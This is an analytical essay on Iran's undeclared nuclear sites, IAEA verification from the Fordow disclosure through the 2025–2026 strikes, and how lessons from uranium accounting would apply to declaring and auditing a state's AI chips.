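On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to build a second enrichment plant, for uranium enriched up to 5%, and that construction had begun. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they had found the plant and accused Iran of hiding it. State Department spokesman Ian Kelley said the United States had been watching it "for several years" (*Remarks by Department Spokesperson Ian Kelley on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). According to a U.S. government question-and-answer paper, Washington had kept quiet because analysts became highly confident that the site was an enrichment plant only in 2009, and officials wanted the strongest possible case before going public. They began coordinating with allies that summer and planned to have a briefing ready by the third week of September.

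Fordow was harder to identify than Natanz because Iran put it in tunnels under a mountain, on a Revolutionary Guard base. Outside estimates usually put the halls 80 to 90 meters deep. Daily Alert's *U.S. Background Briefing on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) quotes an American official who called the site "very heavily disguised". According to public U.S. government talking points, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organization knew about it.

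American officials said Iran wrote its letter because it had learned that the site was no longer secret. The journalist Gareth Porter argued instead, in *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Global Issues, 2009), that Iran had never meant to hide the plant from the IAEA permanently and was waiting for a politically useful moment to disclose it. He is right that no public evidence shows why Iran wrote, and the next day Iran also sent the agency design information it had been withholding about a planned reactor. But after at least two years of silence, a letter in the same week as the planned briefing is easier to explain if Iran had learned of the site's discovery.

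Inspectors visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2009) reported that the plant had room for sixteen linked groups of centrifuges, about 3,000 machines, but that none had arrived yet. The layout matched both Iran's declaration and the detailed descriptions that several governments had given the agency. Inspectors could not tell from the visit what Iran had meant to do with the plant.

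### Why 3,000 centrifuges looked suspicious

American officials argued that Fordow was too small to supply a nuclear power station. They also estimated that it could make enough material for one or two weapons a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

Iran's production figures for Natanz allow a rough check. Between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, Natanz turned about 7 tonnes of natural uranium into 625 kg of low-enriched uranium. If that product was 3.5% U-235, and the 3,936 centrifuges running at the end of the period had run throughout, then 3,000 such machines would do about 1,700 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year.

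| Task for 3,000 centrifuges | Separative work units needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes of LEU, roughly a year's fuel for a large power reactor | 87,000 | About 50 years |
| One significant quantity of HEU, starting from natural uranium | 5,400 | About 3 years |
| One significant quantity of HEU, starting from LEU | 1,300 | About 9 months |

These estimates assume tails of 0.3% U-235 when the plant starts from natural uranium and 1% when it starts from LEU. The American figure of one or two weapons a year makes sense only if Iran used LEU or better centrifuges. One significant quantity would take about a tonne of LEU, and Natanz had made nearly 1.2 tonnes. But that LEU was under IAEA surveillance, so Iran could not have used it at Fordow without a serious risk of alerting inspectors. To make HEU in secret, Iran would also have needed a hidden source of uranium gas, and the inspectors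 had not found one.

Iran said Fordow was a backup, so that enrichment would not stop if somebody bombed Natanz. A backup meant to preserve skills and equipment would not need to fuel a power station. The fear of attack was also reasonable, as the bombing of both plants in 2025 showed. It explains the tunnels and some of the secrecy, since telling inspectors about a site could reveal it to an attacker. American analysts did not regard the plant as proof of a weapons program, and still judged that Iran had suspended its weapons work in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. But Iran did not keep to 5% enrichment. By November 2012 it had installed 2,784 centrifuges at Fordow and was using 696 of them to enrich uranium to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*.

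### When did Iran have to declare a new plant?

Code 3.1 of the technical arrangements attached to a safeguards agreement sets the deadline for telling the IAEA about a new facility. The original text required a state to provide design information at least 180 days before uranium entered the plant. In 1992 the Board asked states to accept a stricter version that required them to inform the agency as soon as they decided to build. Iran accepted it on 26 February 2003, days after ElBaradei's visit to Natanz.

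Iran therefore had no duty to declare Natanz when the exiles held their press conference. In its June 2003 report, the IAEA listed Iran's failures to report the imported uranium and the places where workers had stored or used it, but it did not list the construction of Natanz as a failure. But Iran probably declared the pilot plant late. It first fed uranium into the plant on 25 June 2003, so the old deadline would have fallen in late December 2002, two months before Iran declared the plant.

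In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was returning to the original text of the rule on reporting new sites, which let it keep a site secret during construction as long as it gave notice before uranium went in. Iran's letter about Fordow was early under that text, since the plant was not due to start until 2011, but years late under the stricter version. Iran pointed out that its parliament had never ratified the change to the stricter version. Porter (Common Dreams, 2009) connects the decision to return to the original text with Iran's fear of an American air attack.

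The IAEA rejected this because Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the arrangements only if both sides agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) supports the agency on this point, but also notes a March 2009 statement by the IAEA's legal adviser about Iran's refusal to provide design information for two reactors. The adviser said it was "difficult to conclude" that the refusal by itself breached the safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, took a harder line in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). Shortly before Fordow became public, he listed starting construction without informing the agency among the clear cases of non-compliance. The Board called Iran's silence about Fordow "inconsistent with" the arrangements, but made no formal finding of non-compliance over it.

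Iran's argument also depends on when it decided to build Fordow. It said the atomic energy organization received the site in the second half of 2007, a few months after the return to the old rule. Other governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, when even by Iran's account the stricter text applied. Satellite images show construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. They do not settle the matter, because Iran said the tunnels were one of several emergency shelters it had built for various organizations. The IAEA asked for original drawings and access to the designers, but by November 2015 Iran still had not provided everything the agency wanted.

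Iran has the weaker legal case on Code 3.1, because one party normally cannot cancel an agreed change alone. In 2006 the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment work, and Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* treats building Fordow as a violation of that order too. Still, Fordow contained no nuclear material when Iran declared it, and failing to report a construction site is less serious than secretly enriching uranium.

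Under the original text of Code 3.1, an unannounced plant with no uranium in it could be a lawful project or the start of a secret one, and outsiders might not be able to tell which until 180 days before it opened. Under the stricter text, building a plant without announcing it is already a violation.

### What each source contributed

Intelligence services found both plants. They had agents, purchasing data and reconnaissance satellites, and could watch a suspicious excavation for years, but they chose when to share what they knew.

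The exiles publicized Natanz, but the IAEA already had its coordinates. When ElBaradei asked Iran about the site in September 2002, he referred to press reports. The public accusation probably made it easier for him to ask, because he did not have to reveal what a government had told the agency in confidence.

Commercial satellite images let outsiders check claims about Natanz, and later let the IAEA look back at the construction of Fordow. But according to published accounts, nobody first noticed either plant by browsing such images.

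Inspectors found neither plant, but they were mainly responsible for showing what had happened inside Iran's program. They established that the 1991 import was missing from Iran's accounts, recovered particles from a renovated workshop, and asked technical questions that Iran could not answer with its original explanation. This work depended on access, and Iran delayed the sampling at Kalaye for about six months.

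### How long the sites stayed hidden

| What Iran had not declared | Start | When outsiders exposed it or Iran admitted it | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge program | 1985 | February 2003 | About 18 |
| Imported natural uranium | 1991 | February 2003 | About 12 |
| Centrifuge work at Kalaye Electric | 1997 | February 2003 | About 6 |
| Natanz plants | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 |
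| Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 |

The large construction sites were exposed fastest, before Iran had enriched any uranium in them. The smaller activities stayed hidden much longer, and inspectors uncovered them while in Iran to ask about Natanz. If Iran had delayed building a big plant, Kalaye might have stayed secret for longer.

Natanz and Fordow are weak evidence that outsiders usually expose a hidden plant within about three years, because a list of exposed sites leaves out those still hidden and so makes detection look quicker than it is. Suppose countries start building 100 hidden sites in the same year, and outsiders have a 20% chance each year of finding each site that is still hidden. After five years, they will have found about 67 sites, in an average of 2.6 years. If the yearly chance is only 5%, they will have found about 23, in an average of 2.9 years.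 An observer who sees only the discoveries could hardly tell the two cases apart, although 77 sites remain hidden in the second. Baker found that the weapons programs inspectors missed came to light or ended before producing a weapon, but this finding has the same weakness, since nobody can count a program that is still secret.

The public record can also make detection look worse than it is. Intelligence services watched Fordow for several years before the public heard of it, and they may be watching other sites that the public doesn't know about.

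Iran was also unusually easy to suspect. Governments had been warning the IAEA about it for a decade before the exiles spoke, and the plants were big projects that needed foreign technology and years of digging. Natanz and Fordow are good evidence that a closely watched country will struggle to finish a large enrichment plant in secret, but much weaker evidence about a small workshop or a country that nobody is watching.

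The IAEA told its Board that Iran's late declaration of Fordow had reduced the agency's confidence that Iran had no other nuclear facilities under construction. Iran answered that it had none. In November 2009 the agency asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any more. From 2019 the agency reported uranium particles at three other places that Iran had not declared. As of June 2026 it did not know the precise location of an enrichment plant that Iran had announced a year earlier.

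## Iran after exposure: declarations nobody could confirm, and the attacks of 2025

The IAEA also suspected that Iran had worked on a bomb design, which uranium accounting is poorly suited to detect. From 2002 the agency gathered information about possible weapons work through its own inquiries and from other governments and Iran. In November 2011 it set out this information under twelve headings and judged it credible overall.

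Ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 about how to settle these questions produced no agreement. Iran and the IAEA made progress only when Iran was also negotiating limits on its nuclear program with the United States and five other powers. Those negotiations produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for resolving every question about the past by the end of the year.

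### Three and a half years to see one building

One of the questions concerned a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Other governments had given the IAEA satellite images and other information indicating that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder seemed to be a chamber for containing the blast from up to 70 kg of high explosive. Engineers could use such a chamber to test how evenly a nuclear bomb's explosives squeeze its core.

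The IAEA asked to visit the building in February 2012, but Iran did not allow the visit until September 2015. In the meantime, commercial satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing its outer walls and part of the roof, and letting large amounts of liquid run out of it. They also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

When the head of the agency, Yukiya Amano, finally went inside on 20 September 2015, he saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency's samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage should have left behind, and newly acquired satellite images supported the earlier signs of a cylinder. The samples did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

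The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation, and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened. An innocent government would have little reason to renovate a storehouse while inspectors were waiting to sample it. If Iran's explanation was true, the alterations destroyed the evidence that could have confirmed it.

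### How the file closed in 2015

The agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear weapon. Some uncoordinated work continued afterward, and between 2005 and 2009 it included computer modeling of a nuclear explosion. According to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the agency thought none of this had gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring some relevant skills. It found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009.

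Iran had met every deadline in the timetable, but its answers were often poor. For example, it said it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five such accidents. The agency found that the accidents were unrelated to the detonator work and did not match its dates. Iran also denied that there had been any coordinated weapons program, but confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organizations involved.

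The Board of Governors closed its inquiry in December 2015, which cleared the way for the JCPOA to take effect. Governments had accepted an incomplete account of the past in exchange for limits on enrichment and closer inspection in future. The bargain was defensible, but it did not mean that they believed Iran's declarations were complete. Iran has since argued that the matter was settled for good then, including in its official reply to a later IAEA report, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

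### The archive and four undeclared places

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of weapons documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the IAEA now has all of it. The archive covers the Amad Plan, which they describe as a crash program to build nuclear weapons that formally ended in 2003. They say Iran began the Fordow plant under this plan to make weapon-grade uranium from the low-enriched uranium produced at Natanz. That would explain Fordow's small size, which puzzled outsiders in 2009. However, Albright and his coauthors take a hard line on Iran, and the IAEA's own May 2025 report did not discuss Fordow's origins.

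Inspectors had good reason to be careful with documents supplied by Iran's enemy, since the papers on Iraq's supposed uranium purchase from Niger had been false. They could test the allegations by looking for uranium. In 2019 the IAEA questioned Iran about four undeclared places. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) and the analysis by Albright and colleagues describe what followed.

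| Place | What the IAEA believes Iran did there | What Iran did to the site | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Turned uranium metal into flakes for a device that starts a chain reaction | Razed it in 2003 and 2004 | Nothing they could usefully sample |
| Marivan | Tested explosives for an implosion bomb in 2003 | Razed part of it after the IAEA asked for access | Depleted uranium particles |
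| Varamin | Processed uranium ore and made small amounts of centrifuge gas, 1999–2003 | Demolished most buildings in 2004 | Particles of processed uranium |
| Turquzabad | Stored contaminated equipment, nuclear material or both until 2018 | Scraped the ground from November 2018 | Natural, low enriched and slightly depleted uranium particles |

Planting matching uranium particles at three sites inside Iran would be much harder than forging a document. Iran could still have had an innocent explanation, as it mostly did for the HEU particles at Natanz. In 2023 it offered a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan, and the agency stopped pursuing the question but did not change its view of the explosives tests. For Varamin and Turquzabad, Iran gave inspectors nothing to check, saying only that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the source and that no nuclear work or storage had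 taken place there.

Some of the enriched particles at Turquzabad contained U-236, an isotope that forms in uranium inside a reactor. The agency believes that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad, but the activities it thinks Iran carried out at Varamin would not explain these particles. It also believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. Iran says workers dismantled all the containers there, but it has not provided the information it promised about where the pieces went.

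Varamin also shows the limits of the agency's 2015 finding that there was no indication of an undeclared nuclear fuel cycle beyond what Iran had already admitted. The finding accurately described what the agency had seen, but the agency later assessed that Iran had secretly processed uranium at a pilot plant there for about four years and had demolished the plant more than a decade before the report.

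Iran benefited somewhat from thorough demolition. In January 2022 the agency stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian, partly because Iran had leveled the site so completely that further work was unlikely to help. The case of Turquzabad, where cleaners had left particles behind, stayed open. The agency later stressed that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved".

### The missing uranium metal

A similar problem arose in the uranium accounts. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at a Tehran laboratory made uranium metal, which Iran declared only later. In 2011, inspectors found a possible gap of several kilograms of natural uranium in the records of these experiments. The agency looked again in 2014 and decided the gap was within ordinary measurement error.

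In March 2022 inspectors at a conversion plant watched Iran dissolve 302.7 kg of uranium from the laboratory, in scrap and pieces of metal. Dissolving scrap makes it uniform and easier to measure. The measured amount did not match Iran's declaration, and by May 2024 the agency had concluded that measurement errors could not explain the material missing from the old experiments. Iran called the result "not correct".

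In its May 2025 report, the agency connected this gap to the four places. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency assessed that the laboratory had made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that the flakes at Lavisan-Shian came from this metal. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the rest, mixed it with declared material or kept it.

Ten kilograms of natural uranium contains only about 70 grams of U-235, so it could not fuel a bomb. The uranium mattered because it connected the laboratory with the weapons work. The agency had also revised its conclusions about the same experiments as its measurements improved, which is a reason to be cautious when inspectors attribute a gap to measurement error.

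### June 2025

In its May 2025 report, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). It also newly assessed that Iran had tested four full-scale hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan in 2003. Iran had told the agency in 2015 that it had never done such work in a hemispherical or spherical shape.

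The agency did not report that a weapons program was still running. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the case that Iran broke its safeguards obligations as compelling, but notes that the evidence concerns work done before 2003. Albright and his coauthors object to the word "structured" because they believe a smaller, better disguised effort continued after 2003.

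Iran's enrichment was a more immediate worry. The United States left the JCPOA in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limit of 3.67% U-235. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Iran had declared this stockpile, and inspectors had been checking it. Enriching to 60% under safeguards does not violate the NPT.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time since 2005. The resolution, published by the IAEA, cited Iran's cleaning of sites and its failure to give technically credible explanations for the uranium particles. The same day, Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

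The United States joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, at Natanz and Fordow. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law of 2 July. The attackers had claimed that Iran's past was unexplained, but they were also worried about how quickly it could make a bomb. No answer about Turquzabad could have removed that worry while Iran kept its uranium enriched to 60%.

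### Where the uranium is now

The IAEA had been losing knowledge of Iran's program for years before the attacks. In 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and cut back the extra monitoring required by the JCPOA. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported this gap in May, while inspectors could still check the declared uranium. After 13 June they lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium too.

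The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching enough of it to 90% for one significant quantity would take only about 60 separative work units, compared with 5,400 starting from natural uranium. About 220 centrifuges of the type Iran was running in 2009 could do this in six months, if the tails were 20% U-235 and everything worked well. Inspectors looking for a hidden plant would therefore have to find one much smaller than Fordow, without knowing how many centrifuges Iran has.

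In February 2026 the agency reported for the first time where some of this uranium had been stored, in an underground area at Isfahan, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrances, but inspectors could not see what the vehicles were carrying. By then Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. It had not let them into the bombed facilities.

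American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, advising them on verification. Two days after the second meeting, a new war began, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would resume (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)), but they largely did not. In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By November President Donald Trump was calling the memorandum a "waste of time", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

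In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency did not know the size, composition or location of the HEU stockpile. It still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the uranium. Suppose they found 400 kg of it in the Isfahan tunnels and Iran said that bombs had destroyed the rest. The missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of U-235, one significant quantity. To show that it was in the rubble, Iran would need to recover and measure it, or produce records that inspectors had reason to trust. The attackers created part of this uncertainty, but Iran has increased it by keeping inspectors away for a year and a half.

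### Does openness help an attacker?

Iran argues that inspections would help its enemies bomb it. In November 2026 it told IAEA members that information from inspectors could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's Board. It cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said Iran had built sites underground because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). He also said the agency could not demand access to bombed sites without condemning the attacks.

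This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which a visit that reassures a rival also shows it what to hit. Iran has some evidence that inspections carry this risk. The three plants that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025 were all under inspection, and the attack came on the day inspectors were due at a fourth. In Iraq, some UN inspectors had planted sensing devices unrelated to their mandate. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has also accused Grossi of passing on sensitive information, but gives no evidence for the charge. The IAEA's secrets can leak, however. According to its May 2025 report, Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

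But Western intelligence services had found Natanz and Fordow before Iran declared them, so Iran's declarations did not lead the attackers there. At most, inspections added details such as the layout and the number of centrifuges. Iran's argument is stronger for the Isfahan plant and the HEU, whose locations its enemies may not know.

The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues the opposite, that "Transparency is the surest protection against attack". It attributes the strikes to the uranium stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it. But inspectors could still verify that stockpile until the bombing started. The argument fits the war of 2026 better. By then inspectors had not seen the uranium for eight months, and there were no inspection results to reassure a government that feared a secret bomb.

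Whether Iran gains by declaring a plant depends on how much doing so reduces the risk of attack. Suppose Iran would lose 100 units of value if the plant were destroyed and another 100 from the rest of a war. If the plant is secret, the chance of war is 30%, and an attacker would then have a 20% chance of finding and destroying it, so the expected loss is 0.3 × (100 + 20), or 36. If Iran declares the plant, the chance that an attacker would destroy it in a war rises to 90%.

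| Chance of war after declaring the plant | Expected loss | Better choice for Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | Declare it |
| 19% | 36 | About equal |
| 25% | 47.5 | Keep it secret |

On these numbers, openness is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of war by more than a third. Iranian officials who saw inspected plants bombed in 2025 have reason to doubt that it would. Their secrecy since then did not prevent the 2026 war either, and two attacks are too few to show which policy is safer.

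Arab News reported that in November 2026 Grossi encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors return. A single count of Iran's highly enriched uranium would show where it was on one day, and Iran could move it afterward. But restoring continuity of knowledge would require inspectors to know where the uranium was from then on, and an attacker who obtained that information could use it at any time.

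## Counting AI chips: what a declaration of a state's AI compute would need

No treaty limits how much computing a state may use to develop AI, so no state has to declare its AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models. If governments agreed on a limit, inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a ban on training runs above an agreed size. Inspectors would locate the chips, set aside sites too small to matter, and check that the others were not running banned training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat completeness as a separate task, in which verifiers would have to account for all the work done in known data centers and establish that nobody had a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection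 of chips.

A state that feared an attack might want to declare its chips even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would derail the project by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing. Expecting this, no state would try to build such an AI. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and that they do not advocate attacks.

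Under such a system, a state without a dangerous project is safe only if its rivals believe it has none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security and surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave missiles as the only threat and create a "dangerously unstable situation". A rival would then choose between bombing and doing nothing, and a mistake about hidden chips would do far more harm. But declaring sites would also give rivals a list of targets, which is the objection Iran raises to inspections.

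Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to declare its chips. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover AI governance comprehensively. One of them, the former White House official Chris McGuire, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could manage.

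### What a state would list

Chips are easier to account for than uranium gas or powder because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A perfect account of them should balance exactly, as it should for sealed fuel assemblies. A useful declaration would need at least the following entries.

| Entry | Why inspectors need it | Who outside the state could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and serial number | Some chips are many times faster than others | The chip's designer |
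| Site | Inspectors can visit and count | Inspectors, or servers that measure the chip's distance |
| Owner and main users | The user may be in another country | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Date of arrival | It ties the chip to a shipment | Sellers and foreign customs offices |
| Scrapped chips | A false claim of scrapping hides a working chip | Witnesses, if the state invites them |
| Exported chips | Two states could otherwise claim the same chip, or neither | The importing state |

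The entry for users has no real equivalent in nuclear accounting, because a state cannot use uranium held in another country, while a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia. Some Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A state could therefore list every chip on its own territory and still run a large undeclared project on chips abroad.

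The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia builds each of its Blackwell processors from two large pieces of silicon, so a factory that counts the pieces would report twice as many chips as a customer that counts the processors.

### Records the state does not control

The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, which Scher and Thiergart give as one reason to track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. A handful of companies design most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of this memory.

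Inspectors could check a state's declared chip count against the memory makers' records. Suppose each chip needs eight memory stacks, a state declares that its factories have made 1 million chips, and the memory makers have shipped those factories 9 million stacks. The declared chips account for 8 million. The other million would be enough for 125,000 more chips, so the state would have to show inspectors the unused stacks or explain where they went.

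These records are unreliable if the orders name the wrong buyer. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC's customer list was wrong even though its production figures were right, and an inspector who relied on that list would have left those chips out of China's total.

After they leave the factory, chips may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that American export officials have no reliable way to know where chips end up after the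 first export.

The best outside records cover a shrinking share of China's new chip supply. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there and has stopped selling its H200, the most advanced chip it could legally ship, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Most of the advanced chips that China adds from now on will therefore be smuggled or made at home, and sellers' records are weakest for both. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier, because fewer governments end up with large numbers of chips and so fewer have to take part. This is true of countries that cannot make their own chips, but a country that can will build up a stock whose production records it alone holds, as South Africa alone held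 its enrichment records.

### A balance for one million chips

The figures below are invented to show how a chip balance would work and where its errors would come from. The errors given are standard errors.

| Item | Chips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the country when counting began | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Imported since then | 700,000 | 14,000 |
| Made in the country since then | 150,000 | 15,000 |
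| Exported since then | −50,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total supplied** | **1,000,000** | **about 29,000** |

If the errors are independent, the error in the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 3%. Most of this error comes from the older stock and domestic production. Sellers may have kept no serial numbers for old chips, and nobody outside the country saw the domestic ones being made. Even perfect import records would only reduce the error to 25,000.

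Suppose inspectors then count 930,000 chips in service, and the state says it has scrapped 40,000. That leaves 30,000 unexplained, about one standard error. An honest state would show a gap at least that large about one time in seven, and a state that had hidden 30,000 chips would show one half the time. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the state was hiding 30,000 chips should raise that only to about 30%.

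A gap that ordinary errors can explain could still be useful for training. Nvidia's H100, a common chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training runs achieve only part of the peak, say 30%. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the missing chips could therefore perform

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The missing chips could do that much work about three and a half times over. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The missing chips would need about 21 months to do that much work, and they would have to work together efficiently the whole time.

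The result depends heavily on which chips are missing. Nvidia's older A100 is about a third as fast as the H100, so 30,000 of them would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The same number of Blackwell processors, which are more than twice as fast as the H100, would perform more than 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single total for all chips would hide this difference, so inspectors would need a separate balance for each type.

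The scrapped chips deserve as much suspicion as the missing ones. If the state destroyed them without witnesses, as Iraq did with its weapons in 1991, inspectors have only its word that 40,000 chips are gone, which is more than the number missing. If all the supposedly scrapped and missing chips were working H100s, the state would have 70,000 of them, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It would be cheap to prevent this problem if the parties agreed beforehand that the state would keep dead chips in storage until an inspector had recorded their serial numbers and watched workers shred them.

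Inspectors could check the 930,000 chips in service without looking at every one. If 3% of them did not exist, a random sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% did not exist, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This works because the state has to say in advance where each chip is, and an inspector picks the serial numbers. Sampling tests only the chips in the declaration, so it would not detect any that the state left out.

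Serial numbers would also help account for the 30,000 missing chips. In South Africa, nobody could ask where a particular kilogram of U-235 was. If the seller's records include serial numbers, inspectors could give the state a list of the missing chips, and the state could look for them one at a time in warehouses, repair shops and bankrupt companies. If it found most of them, it would have shown that its gap came from poor records.

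### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip does not appear in the balance if the supply records omit it. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is 15 times the gap in the example. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could perform Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks, though they are probably spread among many owners.

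Such estimates are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% is below the waterline. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the true total would be 200,000 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second.

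A single case can involve thousands of chips. Reuters, as cited in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), reported that an executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed had helped send Chinese companies at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities are still investigating, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. AI Frontiers describes another scheme that moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which works out to at most $37,500 a chip. At that price, the Megaspeed shipments would come to about 200,000 chips, or fewer if they included newer, more expensive models.

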